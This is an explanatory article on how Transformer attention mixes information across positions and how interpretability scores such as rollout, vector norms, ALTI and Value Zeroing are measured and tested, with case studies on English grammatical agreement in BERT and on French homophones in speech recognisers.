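# Why tracking how Transformers mix information across positions helps explain what they do

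## How a Transformer combines information from different positions

A Transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, such as the words of a sentence or the short frames of a recording, by repeatedly updating a list of numbers for each element using information from the others. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and it now underlies most language models and many speech recognisers. A Transformer that generates text writes one piece at a time, and each new piece depends on the input and the text already written. Researchers have developed several ways to estimate how much each element of the input and earlier text contributed to a given output.

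A language model might name Sydney as the capital of Australia for several reasons. It may have taken the name from a document in the prompt that mentions both Sydney and Canberra, or from one that is mistaken. It may have written "Sydney" two sentences earlier and continued in line with its own text. Or nothing in the text may have pointed to Sydney, and the association came from the model's parameters, the numbers fixed by training. These causes call for different repairs, but they all produce the same word, and the usual labels for errors do not distinguish them. *From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) points out that labels such as "contradicts the source" relate an output to a reference without specifying what computation produced it.

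An experiment by Sadi and colleagues shows how easy it is to misjudge where an error began. They collected 111 erroneous answers in which a first wrong fact led to further claims, rewrote that fact, and let the model continue. Correcting the fact reduced the share of answers with a later error from 92.5% to 48.1%, but substituting a different wrong fact helped about as much (p = 0.38). When asked for the fact on its own, the models got it right on only 2 of the 111 items. The error therefore began with missing knowledge and spread through the earlier words, rather than beginning with a slip that kept the model from an answer it had available.

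### Tokens, positions and layers

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are pieces of words in text or short frames in audio. Each token's place in the sequence is its position. A lookup table turns each token into a vector. The original Transformer adds a second vector that encodes the position, because the computation that follows would otherwise not depend on the order of the tokens.

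A representation is the vector that the model holds for one position at one layer. In the 2017 model it had 512 entries. Each layer takes in the representations of all positions and produces a new one for each position. The 2017 model had six layers for the input and six for the output, while the largest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had 48. For a ten-token sentence, that version of GPT-2 therefore computes 480 representations after the initial ten. To predict the next token, the model converts the final representation at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

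### One attention head

Each layer contains several attention heads. A head begins by multiplying every representation $x$ by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value vector for each position:

$$q_i = x_i W_Q, \qquad k_j = x_j W_K, \qquad v_j = x_j W_V$$

The query and the key serve only to compute a match. The value vector is the content that the head will carry over. To update position $i$, the head takes the dot product of its query with the key of every position $j$ it may draw on, divides by the square root of the key's length $d_k$, and passes the results through a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive shares that sum to one. These shares are the attention weights. The head then adds up the value vectors in those proportions:

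$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad z_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

Vaswani and colleagues scaled down the dot products because they suspected that large values would push the softmax into a range where training makes almost no progress.

For example, a model has to choose between "do" and "does" in the test sentence "The pictures of Martha ___ not disgust Anne". Suppose that at the blank a head computes scaled scores of 2 for "pictures", 1 for "Martha" and 0 for "of", and ignore the other words. The softmax gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Suppose also that the value vector for "pictures" has length 0.5 and the one for "Martha" has length 3. The head adds a vector of length 0.33 from "pictures" and one of length 0.73 from "Martha", so "pictures" contributes less than "Martha" even though its weight is larger. This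 is one reason researchers have long disputed how much attention weights explain.

The 2017 model ran eight heads in parallel in each attention step, joined their outputs and multiplied the result by one more matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) show in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that this is equivalent to giving each head its own output matrix and adding up the results. They also point out that the positions a head takes information from can be analysed separately from the information it takes. Queries and keys determine the positions, while the value and output matrices determine the content.

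### What the rest of the layer does

The layer does not replace the old representation with what the heads bring in. It adds the two together, and this addition is the residual connection. A feed-forward layer then processes the sum, and a second residual connection adds its output in turn. With layer normalisation (LN), which rescales the entries of a vector to a standard mean and spread and then applies learned adjustments, one full layer is:

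$$h_i = x_i + \mathrm{Attn}_i(\mathrm{LN}(X)), \qquad x_i^{\text{new}} = h_i + \mathrm{FFN}(\mathrm{LN}(h_i))$$

Here $X$ stands for the representations at all positions. The 2017 model normalised after each addition. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) note in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that modern models normalise before each block, as written here. The feed-forward layer (FFN) is two matrix multiplications with a simple non-linear function between them. In the 2017 model, it expanded each vector from 512 entries to 2,048, then reduced it back to 512.

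Only the attention term contains $X$, so everything else in the layer works on one position at a time. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) bases its method on the fact that if a prediction at the last position needs information from an earlier one, attention must have carried it there. A feed-forward layer can still amplify or cancel what the heads have just delivered, so a measurement of the heads alone may be inaccurate for the layer as a whole.

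Finding that an answer drew on a certain position does not show that the answer appeared in the text there, which complicates the Sydney example. The content may have come from the model's parameters and only passed through that position. Geva and colleagues studied prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which GPT-2 and a similar model, GPT-J, complete with "Apple". They found that early feed-forward layers add facts to the representation at the last token of the subject's name, and that attention later moves the relevant fact to the end of the prompt. When they translated GPT-2's representation of "Iron Man" at layer 40 into vocabulary items, the top candidates included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark", none of which need appear in the prompt.

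The rule that only attention moves information between positions holds for standard Transformers. Mamba, a family of language models without attention, instead carries a running summary along the sequence. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) adapts the methods of Geva and colleagues to it. Sadi and colleagues compared Mamba with Pythia, an attention model trained on the same text and tokens, using prompts that contained a planted falsehood. At 2.8 billion parameters, Pythia repeated the falsehood on 650 of 666 items and Mamba on 566. When asked obscure questions with no helpful text, each answered 3 of 200 correctly. The mechanism seems to affect how often a model repeats a falsehood from its prompt much more than it affects recall, though recall scores this close to zero leave little room for a difference. The models are also small and older, and the two families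 differ in more than attention.

### Encoders and decoders

Transformers come in three arrangements that differ in which positions can exchange information. In an encoder, each position can draw on every other position, whether earlier or later. BERT, a widely studied model that predicts missing words, consists only of an encoder.

In a decoder, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. A mask enforces this by setting the scores of later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. GPT-2 and most of today's chat models are decoder-only. They hold the prompt and the text written so far in a single sequence, and the same heads take information from both.

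In translation, an encoder-decoder model uses its encoder to process the source sentence and its decoder to write the target sentence. Each decoder layer also has a cross-attention step, in which the queries come from the decoder and the keys and value vectors come from the encoder's output. Source information can enter the translation only through cross-attention, while the words already written affect the next word through the decoder's self-attention. Because these routes are separate, it is natural to ask what share of the information behind a translated word came from the source. The separation is imperfect, since the representations of words already written also contain source information absorbed in lower layers. In a decoder-only model, the analyst has to separate the prompt from the output by specifying which positions belong to the prompt.

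### Measuring context mixing

In context mixing, a Transformer incorporates information from other positions into the representation at a given position. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) defines it layer by layer, and *Transformer-specific Interpretability* (Mohebbi, Jumelet and colleagues, 2024) treats it as the fundamental property of the architecture. A context-mixing score estimates how much position $j$ contributed to the representation at position $i$, so a sentence of $n$ tokens gives an $n \times n$ table of scores for every layer. To trace an output back to the original input, researchers have to combine the tables. They often multiply them in order, a procedure called rollout. Ferrando and colleagues report that rollout has drawn criticism for its simple assumptions.

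Some methods arrive at such numbers by decomposition. Because each layer only ever adds to the representation, an analyst can write the final result as a sum and assign each term to a source. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *TPA*, do this for models that answer from retrieved documents. After every block they apply the model's output matrix to the unfinished representation and record the probability of the token that the model eventually produces. The block gets credit for the change:

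$$P_{\text{final}} = \Delta P_{\text{initial}} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(\Delta P^{(l)}_{\text{att}} + \Delta P^{(l)}_{\text{ffn}}\right) + \Delta P_{\text{LN}}$$

Lu and colleagues then divide each attention term among the user's question, the retrieved text, the words already generated and the current token. With the feed-forward layers, the initial vector and the final normalisation, this gives seven sources, whose contributions add up exactly to the token's probability. The total would be exact even if the shares were wrong, because the intermediate probabilities cancel whatever their values. The method splits a head's credit among positions by attention weight, which ignores the size of the value vectors. Its formula for dividing credit among heads also gives every head in a layer a share of the same sign, including any head that made the token less likely. The seven numbers may still work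 well as inputs to a detector of unsupported answers.

The alternative is to change something and see what happens, for example by ablation, which means removing or blanking part of the input or the model. In an example from *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, a version of BERT had to choose between a singular and a plural verb. Replacing the subject noun, "pictures", with a marker for an unknown word lowered the probability of the correct verb by 0.99. A drop that large is strong evidence that the word mattered, but a drop of zero is harder to interpret. If a film review contains two words of praise, deleting one may change nothing because the other is enough. Blanking a word also alters the queries and keys, and hence the attention pattern that the analyst wanted to study. For that reason, Value Zeroing, the score that the same paper proposes, sets only a token's value vector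 to zero.

Attention knockout leaves the input alone and blocks chosen positions from drawing on chosen others. It uses the same device as the decoder's mask, minus infinity before the softmax. Geva and colleagues blocked the last position of prompts like "Beats Music is owned by" from the subject's tokens, across nine neighbouring layers of GPT-2 or five of GPT-J. In the middle and upper layers the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking the remaining words cost 35–45%, with the greatest damage in earlier layers, so the relation ("is owned by") reaches the end of the prompt before the subject does. These percentages are relative. *Map the Flow* (2025), which applies the method to video, gives the formula as

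$$\frac{p_{\text{knockout}} - p_{\text{base}}}{p_{\text{base}}} \times 100$$

and by that measure a fall from 0.50 to 0.20 counts as −60%. Geva and colleagues used only prompts that the models completed correctly, about 1,200 for each, so their result describes how recall succeeds and is silent on how it fails. A knockout also disturbs the computation in its own right. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) deals with this by blocking other kinds of connection in the same layers as a control.

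In activation patching, the analyst records an internal representation while the model processes one input and inserts it while the model processes another. Ferrando and colleagues illustrate this with the inputs "Paris is in" and "Rome is in". They insert the output of one feed-forward layer from the Paris run into the Rome run, which changes the prediction from "Italy" to "France". Unlike zeros or random noise, the inserted vector is one the model produces in ordinary use. But later components sometimes compensate for an intervention, which makes the patched component seem less important than it is.

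### Presence, origin and effect

Both kinds of measurement differ in purpose from a probe, which is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from a model's representations, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative in tone. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the representations contain information about the property. Ferrando and colleagues stress that this is a correlation, not evidence that the model uses the information for its predictions.

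In the sentence about Martha's pictures, a probe could show that the representation at the blank encodes "plural". A context-mixing score could indicate that much of that representation came from "pictures". Only an intervention could show that the choice of "do" depends on the plural information. These results can differ because a representation may encode the plural without any later layer using it, and a word may contribute a lot of information, such as its topic, that has no bearing on the verb.

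Researchers judge the resulting explanations by their plausibility, meaning how well they match what people expect, and their faithfulness, meaning how accurately they reflect what the model computed. A score that highlights "pictures" will look right to an English speaker, who expects the verb to depend on that word, whether or not the model works that way. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) warns against confusing plausibility with faithfulness and suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since people will act on it. Because nobody can directly inspect the model's true decision process, researchers rely on indirect tests of faithfulness, such as ablation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that conclusions from these tests can vary with the task and the model, and calls validating faithfulness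 an open problem.

Measuring how a Transformer mixes information across positions is useful if knowing which positions an output drew on helps explain why the model made an error, whether it relied on the context it received, and whether it used a shortcut (a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what the task requires). This can be tested, though some of the evidence is only suggestive. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (2026) uses heat maps to show that linking words draw mostly on earlier words in the same sentence, while content words also draw on distant context. Hallucinated tokens (fluent output that the input does not support) show the same pattern as linking words, but this is only an association. *Back to the Question* (2026) describes a more demanding test on models that answer questions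 about several images, some of them irrelevant. It prevents different sets of later positions from drawing on the irrelevant images, then counts how many of the answers that the distraction had made wrong become correct. If blocking a route corrects an answer, that route was part of the cause of the error.

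## Grammatical agreement: which word decides the form of a verb

Agreement is a convenient test of these measurements because grammar determines which word the verb's form should depend on. In "The pictures of Martha ___ not disgust Anne", the plural noun "pictures" requires "do". "Martha" is closer to the gap and would require "does" if it were the subject. A context-mixing score that works should therefore attribute a good part of the information the model gathers at the gap to "pictures". *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* used such sentences to compare Value Zeroing with older scores.

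### The sentences and the models

The sentences come from BLiMP, a benchmark of English sentence pairs in which a minimal change makes one version ungrammatical. The researchers used five of its datasets, which cover agreement in verbs, determiners ("Jeffrey has not passed ___ museums" needs "these", not "this") and reflexive pronouns ("Many teenagers were helping ___" needs "themselves", not "herself"). In each sentence a cue word determines the correct form, and the researchers located it with a grammatical parser. They used half of the resulting 4,276 sentences for fine-tuning, which is further training on the task itself, and kept the other half for all the tests.

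The main model was the 12-layer version of BERT. It ranked the correct form higher in 96% of cases as released and in 99% after fine-tuning. The researchers wanted high accuracy because if a model often fails at agreement, a low score for the cue could come from a flaw in either the score or the model. They repeated the first of their three tests on RoBERTa and ELECTRA, two close relatives of BERT.

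### What each score counts and what it leaves out

The simplest score is the attention weight itself, averaged over the $H$ heads of a layer:

$$\bar\alpha_{ij} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\alpha^{h}_{ij}$$

This ignores the value vectors, so it measures how well two positions match, not how much content passes between them. It also ignores the residual connection, the normalisation and the feed-forward layer.

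Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, worked on a different gap. Above the first layer, every position already holds a mixture of several words, so attention to the third position in layer 10 is no longer attention to the third word. Their attention rollout traces the mixture back to the input. It averages each layer's table of attention weights $A$ with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for the residual connection, and multiplies the results:

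$$\hat{A}^{(l)} = 0.5\,A^{(l)} + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^{(L)}\,\hat{A}^{(L-1)}\cdots\hat{A}^{(1)}$$

The product adds up every route by which information from a word could have reached a position, including routes that pass through other words. It still leaves out value vectors and feed-forward layers, and it assumes an equal split between attention and the residual connection, which nobody had measured.

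Abnar and Zuidema also tested rollout on agreement. They trained a six-layer model to predict whether the coming verb would be singular or plural from openings such as "the key to the cabinets", then blanked out each word in turn and recorded the effect. In the final layer, raw attention correlated with these effects at 0.29 and rollout at 0.71. The result is strong, but it comes from a small model trained only on this task.

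The value vectors enter with Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*. They measure the length (the norm) of the vector that a head adds to its sum:

$$\left\lVert \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j) \right\rVert, \qquad f(x) = (x W_V + b_V)\,W_O$$

Here $f(x_j)$ is the value vector after multiplication by the head's output matrix. In BERT, the lengths of these vectors often offset the attention weights. The separator token, which BERT's input format places after each passage, receives very large weights, but the larger the weight, the shorter the token's vector tends to be (a correlation of −0.69 across heads and sentences). BERT seems to direct attention there when a head has nothing to collect. Among ordinary words, rarer ones tend to have longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), but frequency has almost no relation to the attention weight (0.06), so attention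 maps, which show only the weights, don't reveal this difference.

A year later the same group added the rest of the attention block. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, split the block's output exactly into one vector per input position. With $g$ for the share of the layer normalisation that falls on each term, the scores are:

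$$\Big\lVert g\Big(\sum_h \alpha^h_{ij} f^h(x_j)\Big)\Big\rVert \;\; (j \neq i), \qquad \Big\lVert g\Big(\sum_h \alpha^h_{ii} f^h(x_i)\Big) + g(x_i)\Big\rVert \;\; (j = i)$$

The formula lets us check rollout's assumption of an equal split. By attention weights alone, 97% of the update at an average BERT position comes from other positions. Under rollout's assumption, the figure is 49%. Measured by vector length, with the residual connection and normalisation included, it is 19% in BERT and 16% in RoBERTa.

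*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* argues that the low figure of 19% understates the role of context, because it counts everything the residual connection carries upward as "the word itself", even though earlier layers have already mixed context into that vector. This seems right for the model as a whole, but 19% is still a fair description of how little each attention step changes within a single layer.

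*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) points out further problems with using vector length. Two vectors of equal length can push a representation in different directions, and a few unusually large entries can dominate the length. The paper's score, ALTI, instead measures how close each position's vector is to the block's output $y_i$, and sets the contribution to zero if the vector is too far away. An extension, ALTI+, adapts it to translation models. Like the 2021 norms, ALTI stops before the feed-forward layer. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (2023) later extended the norms to that layer.

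Value Zeroing gets past the feed-forward layer by a cruder route. To measure what position $j$ contributes to position $i$, it sets the value vector of $j$ to zero in every head, runs the rest of the layer as usual, and compares the new output with the original:

$$C_{ij} = 1 - \cos\!\left(x_i^{\text{new}},\; x_i^{\text{new},\,\neg j}\right)$$

The comparison takes place at the end of the layer, so it includes the effects of everything in the layer. The researchers chose cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors, and found the same pattern with other distances. The score does not measure a word's relevance to a particular decision. A word that changes the representation's topic gets the same score as one that changes its grammatical number if both turn the vector by the same angle.

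### A worked example

In a simplified example, one attention head at the gap in "The keys to the cabinet ___" attends only to "The", "keys" and "cabinet". Each representation has two entries, the residual connection carries the vector (1, 0), and there is no normalisation or feed-forward layer. The head multiplies each word's value vector by its attention weight, adding 0.7 × (0.1, 0) for "The", 0.2 × (0, 2) for "keys" and 0.1 × (1, 0) for "cabinet", so the output is (1.17, 0.40). Zeroing the value vector of "keys" changes the output to (1.17, 0), which points in a clearly different direction. Zeroing the value vector of "The" gives (1.10, 0.40), which points in nearly the same direction as the original output.

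| Word | Attention weight | Value vector | Weighted length | Value Zeroing | Deleting the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.7 | (0.1, 0) | 0.07 | 0.0002 | 0.102 |
| keys | 0.2 | (0, 2) | 0.40 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| cabinet | 0.1 | (1, 0) | 0.10 | 0.0004 | 0.002 |

The word that receives the most attention contributes the least. Weighted length and Value Zeroing rank the words in the same order, but "keys" leads "cabinet" by a factor of 4 on weighted length and by a factor of more than 100 on Value Zeroing. The vector from "cabinet" points the same way as the residual vector, so adding it lengthens the result without turning it much, which has little effect on the cosine distance that Value Zeroing measures.

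The last column shows why zeroing a value vector is different from deleting the token. Deletion removes the word from the softmax, so the remaining weights grow until they sum to one again. Without "The", the weight of "keys" rises from 0.2 to 0.67 and that of "cabinet" from 0.1 to 0.33. The output becomes (1.33, 1.33), a bigger change than any other deletion produces. "The" contributed almost nothing to the original output, but it looks like the most important word on this measure because deleting it increases the other words' weights. With Value Zeroing, "The" keeps its weight of 0.7 but contributes nothing, so the attention pattern doesn't change.

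### Three tests of the scores

For the first test, the researchers normalised each score so that the values in a sentence summed to one, then measured the cue word's share of the total and its rank. Raw attention scores did worse than random ones at identifying the cue, which is not very surprising because BERT gives so much attention to its special markers. Vector norms did considerably better. Adding the residual connection and normalisation made the results worse again, so much so that they would suggest BERT can't use the cue at all, which is hard to reconcile with its 96% accuracy. Of all the context-mixing scores, Value Zeroing gave the cue the largest share in every layer. The same held for RoBERTa and ELECTRA.

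The second test uses probing. If a layer moves number information from the cue to the gap, a probe of the gap's representation should get better at telling singular from plural. The researchers measured the probe's performance by compression, which is the number of bits needed to send the labels without the representations divided by the number needed with them. A compression of 1 means the representations don't help. In the fine-tuned BERT, compression rose from 1.52 to 1.72 at layer 4 and from 2.03 to 2.45 at layer 9. Value Zeroing showed more use of the cue in the same two layers.

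The third test is ablation. The researchers replaced each input word in turn with a marker for an unknown word and measured how much the probability of the correct form fell, calculating that probability over only the two candidate forms. They then ranked the words in each sentence by this drop and by each score, using rollout to combine the context-mixing scores across layers. The table gives the rank correlations for both tests, first for BERT as released and then for the fine-tuned version.

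| Score | With probing, across layers | With ablation, across words |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.07 / −0.02 | −0.01 / 0.00 |
| Raw attention | 0.10 / 0.08 | −0.10 / −0.07 |
| Vector norms | 0.52 / 0.56 | 0.19 / 0.14 |
| Norms with residual connection and normalisation | 0.12 / 0.17 | −0.08 / −0.17 |
| ALTI | −0.01 / −0.12 | 0.17 / 0.19 |
| Value Zeroing | **0.65 / 0.64** | **0.26 / 0.31** |

The probing column deserves some caution. BERT has twelve layers, so each correlation rests on about a dozen points, and the gap between 0.65 for Value Zeroing and 0.52 for plain norms could easily be noise. Probing performance also rises steadily with depth on this task, so any score that rises with depth will correlate with it. Conversely, the gradient methods, which estimate a word's importance from how sensitive the output is to small changes in its vector, had correlations between −0.77 and −1.00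 because their scores for the cue are highest in the lowest layers. The researchers conclude that gradients are unsuitable for analysing single layers, which seems fair, but this doesn't show that gradients are bad at ranking input words.

In the ablation column, Value Zeroing has the highest correlations of the scores compared, at 0.26 and 0.31, but these leave most of the ordering unexplained. The raw attention row shows rollout in its original form, which reached 0.71 in Abnar and Zuidema's small model but is slightly worse than chance in BERT.

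Ablation may account for part of the shortfall. In an agreement sentence, one word matters a great deal and the others hardly at all, so much of a rank correlation depends on the order of words whose effects are close to zero, which noise can change. In *RIFT*, which used other models and tasks, Jin, Dong and Li (2026) replaced the same words twice with different random substitutes, and the two sets of effects correlated at only 0.59 to 0.71. Blanking a word also shifts the attention pattern, which Value Zeroing keeps fixed, so the two measurements would differ somewhat even if both were perfect. Rollout may also lose information when it combines the layers. It is unclear how much each of these contributes to the shortfall.

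In one example, the scores differed on which word mattered most to BERT's choice of verb. Given "The pictures of some hat ___ scaring Marcus", the fine-tuned model correctly chose "were" over "is". Gradient methods tended to highlight "hat", the singular noun that would have led to "is". Attention-based scores were highest for the marker at the start of the input. Value Zeroing highlighted "pictures", and ablation confirmed that result. Someone who trusted the gradient methods here would have concluded that BERT relied on "hat" to choose the correct verb. However, this is a single sentence, chosen to illustrate how the scores can differ.

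### Does the model really use the cue?

A score does well on the first test if it identifies the word a grammarian would choose. If BERT produced "do" in some other way, a faithful score would perform badly on this test and a merely plausible one would perform well. The researchers partly address this problem through the design, in which the cue is supposed to be the only information in the sentence that determines the verb's form. If so, a model that is right 96% of the time must be getting the form from the cue.

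That argument mostly works, but it assumes that only one word shows the number, and some of the sentences have several. In "Many teenagers were helping ___", the words "many" and "were" are plural as well. In *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023) left out two of BLiMP's subject-verb datasets because many of the sentences in them have a word such as "many" or "most" before the subject, and a model could take the number from either word. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* used one of those two among its five datasets. Even when only one word shows the number, the information may not go directly to the gap. The position of "of" could pick up "plural" from "pictures" in a low layer and pass it on in a higher one. A score that gave "pictures" little credit in the higher layer would then be correct, but it would do worse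 on the test.

Ablation is a better check on the first test's ranking because it doesn't assume which word should matter. It measures how the model's choice changes when words are removed, and Value Zeroing correlates with the results more than the other scores do. This gives the ranking some support, but the correlations are weak, and 0.31 would be a poor basis for trusting the score on a sentence where the cue isn't already known. For BERT's agreement sentences, the evidence that the model relies on the cue comes mainly from accuracy and ablation. Value Zeroing adds a plausible account of the layers in which this happens.

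### Decoder-only models

In 2023, Ferrando and colleagues extended the study of agreement to decoder-only models, testing three sizes of GPT-2 and small versions of OPT and BLOOM. Their method, ALTI-Logit, uses a different score, which estimates how much each earlier word adds to the gap between the model's logits (raw scores) for, say, "has" and "have", so a word that affects only the topic gets no credit.

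Each position in a layer raises or lowers the logit of the next word, and ALTI estimates the mixture of input words at that position. Suppose two positions add 10 and 4 to the logit, and "upon" makes up half of the first and a quarter of the second. Then "upon" contributes 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6 to the logit.

Ferrando and colleagues found that this method identified the cue more reliably than gradients or deleting words from the input. On subject-verb agreement, where the cue can be far from the verb, it also beat a simpler version that ignores mixing between positions. They then compared sentences that GPT-2 got right with those it got wrong, and found that errors were considerably more likely when the cue contributed little to the decision. A result like this would make such scores useful for explaining errors, because it links a wrong verb to a specific failure to bring in the subject. The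 link is still only a correlation, since they did not restore the missing contribution to see whether GPT-2 then chose the right verb form. They advise using the method as a debugging tool alongside others.

Rollout has performed poorly in decoders. Abnar and Zuidema warned in 2020 that it would favour early tokens there, because each position can draw on earlier positions but not later ones. Jin and colleagues measured this bias in 2026, using three Qwen3 models, one Llama 3.2 model and 576 prompts. Most of the prompts were artificial look-up tasks, and the rest were questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Across their datasets, rollout's ranking of tokens correlated with closeness to the answer at between −0.54 and −0.91, so it mostly reflected how early a token came. Its correlation with the actual effect of replacing a token averaged 0.32 on the Wikipedia questions and 0.23 or less on the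 artificial tasks.

The bias arises because rollout adds up every route from a token to the answer position, so a vast number of weak routes outweighs a few strong ones. In a 28-layer decoder, the token just before the answer position has 28 routes, while a token 100 places back has about 3 × 10²⁷. When Jin and colleagues scored each token by its single best route instead, the correlation rose to between 0.52 and 0.68, close to what a second random replacement of the same token achieves. Replacing attention weights with vector norms in this scheme did not improve results on the look-up tasks and made the Wikipedia results slightly worse, so the BERT finding about value vectors does not automatically apply to decoders. Jin and colleagues used models with at most 4 billion parameters and prompts of at most 307 tokens, and they did not test Value Zeroing. But combining Value Zeroing tables by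 rollout in a decoder involves the same multiplication, so it is likely to produce some of the same bias.

Other recent work has moved towards scores that start from the answer. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) keeps the attention weights because they take little compute, but learns how much to count each head, since heads do different jobs. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) works backwards from the answer token through both the attention weights and the value vectors. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it reports higher faithfulness than rollout, gradients and a newer context-mixing method across factual recall, reading comprehension and film reviews. The people who built the winning method also ran the comparison, as is true of nearly all comparisons in this area, including the one that introduced Value Zeroing.

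Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, used Value Zeroing as a baseline on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They describe it as computationally heavy because it takes many forward passes, which hardly matters for a ten-word sentence but matters a lot for a long prompt. Their main criticism is that a common faithfulness test keeps each word with a probability equal to its score, so a method that gives high scores to everything keeps more of the text and looks more faithful than it is. When they made all methods keep the same expected amount of text, no single method was best at finding words sufficient to preserve the prediction, though their own gradient-based method did well at finding words whose removal changes it. This flaw doesn't affect the BERT ablation results, because a rank correlation depends only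 on the order of the scores.

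## French homophones: how speech recognisers choose a spelling they cannot hear

Spoken French generally marks singular and plural only on determiners and pronouns, while written French also marks them on nouns, adjectives and verbs. "Livre" (book) and "livres" (books) sound the same, so anyone writing down "Elle a perdu les livres" ("She lost the books") adds the final "s" because "les" sounds different from "le", the singular article. A speech recogniser also has to get the number from "les". It could use the sound of "les" in the recording or, if it writes its transcript word by word, the "les" it has just written. *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) uses context-mixing scores to find out which source different recognisers rely on.

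### The recordings and the recognisers

The recordings come from the French test set of Common Voice, a public collection of transcribed speech. Mohebbi and colleagues searched the test set's 26 hours for three patterns in which a cue word determines the spelling of a target word.

| Pattern | Example | Cue | Target | Utterances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | "une vie" | une | vie | 720 |
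| Pronoun and verb | "ils ignorent" | ils | ignorent | 257 |
| Determiner, noun and verb | "les enfants se révoltent" | les enfants | révoltent | 23 |

The study left out nouns with an audible plural, such as "œil" and "yeux", and kept only verb forms that sound the same in the singular and the plural. It also kept only examples in which every model had transcribed both the cue and the target correctly. The models must therefore have found the grammatical number somewhere, but the study has no wrong transcripts to explain.

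Some of the cues may also be ambiguous in sound. "Il" and "ils" are pronounced alike before a consonant, so "il trouve" and "ils trouvent" sound identical. Before a vowel, as in "ils ignorent", the plural pronoun gains an audible "z". The paper's selection rules don't exclude verbs that start with a consonant, so for part of the pronoun group the spoken cue may carry no information about number.

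Three of the five models are different sizes of Whisper, an encoder-decoder recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022. They have 6, 12 and 24 layers in both the encoder and the decoder. The other two, XLSR-53 and XLSR-1, belong to the wav2vec 2.0 family and have only a 24-layer encoder. Both were trained first on unlabelled recordings (56,000 hours in 53 languages for XLSR-53, 7,000 hours of French for XLSR-1) and then on transcribed French.

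An encoder-only recogniser such as XLSR-53 produces text by connectionist temporal classification. Its output layer picks a character or a blank for each audio frame, and a fixed rule then merges repeated characters and drops the blanks. The characters are not fed back into the model, so if XLSR-53 spells "livres" correctly, the representations of the audio frames must already encode the plural.

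### From audio frames to words

A word in these recordings lasts 369 milliseconds on average and covers 19 encoder frames, so a score between two frames means little by itself. Mohebbi and colleagues located each word with a forced aligner, a program that matches a known transcript to a recording and gives the start and end time of every word. They converted a time $t$ in a recording of length $\mathcal{T}$ with $T$ frames into a frame number:

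$$f = \left\lceil \frac{t}{\mathcal{T}} \times T \right\rceil$$

Whisper pads every recording to 30 seconds and 1,500 frames, so a word spoken between 0.60 and 0.97 seconds occupies frames 30 to 49.

For attention weights and vector norms, the word-level score is an average over all heads and all pairs of frames from the two words. Value Zeroing needs a different adaptation. If $I$ is the set of frames of the target word and $J$ that of the source word, the researchers set the value vectors of all frames in $J$ to zero at once and average the change over the frames in $I$. Written as a distance, the score is:

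$$S_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{1}{|I|} \sum_{n \in I} \left(1 - \cos\left(\tilde{x}_n,\; \tilde{x}_n^{\neg j}\right)\right)$$

Zeroing one frame at a time would probably show little, because neighbouring frames contain much the same sound. But zeroing all of a word's frames together tends to favour long words over short cues such as "les", because long words have more frames to remove. Averaging the norms over the source frames avoids this bias. As in the BERT study, the cue's contribution is its share of the sentence's total score.

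In an encoder-decoder model, the cue can contribute in three places:

- **Within the encoder:** the frames of the spoken cue contribute to the frames of the spoken target.
- **Within the decoder:** the written cue contributes to the token of the target.
- **Across the two:** the encoder's frames for the spoken cue contribute to the token of the target, through cross-attention.

An encoder-only model has only the first of these.

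Assigning frames to words by time is less precise than assigning tokens to words. *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (2026) found that a single frame in the later layers also holds information about the sounds immediately before and after it. A determiner often comes right before its noun, so some frames assigned to "livres" may also hold information about the sounds of "les". Zeroing the frames of "les" in a later layer would not remove that information.

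### Where the number enters

In XLSR-53, the cue contributes most to the target in the middle layers, with the clearest peaks at layers 10, 12 and 15. The same model with random weights gives low, flat scores, so the peaks result from training. In Whisper-medium, scores within the encoder are barely higher than those of a random model, apart from a slight rise at layers 19–21 and 23–24. The decoder uses the cue much more, especially the written cue. For the sentence "On y trouve un aéroport" ("There is an airport there"), Value Zeroing at layer 10 of the decoder links "trouve" to "On" and "aéroport" to "un".

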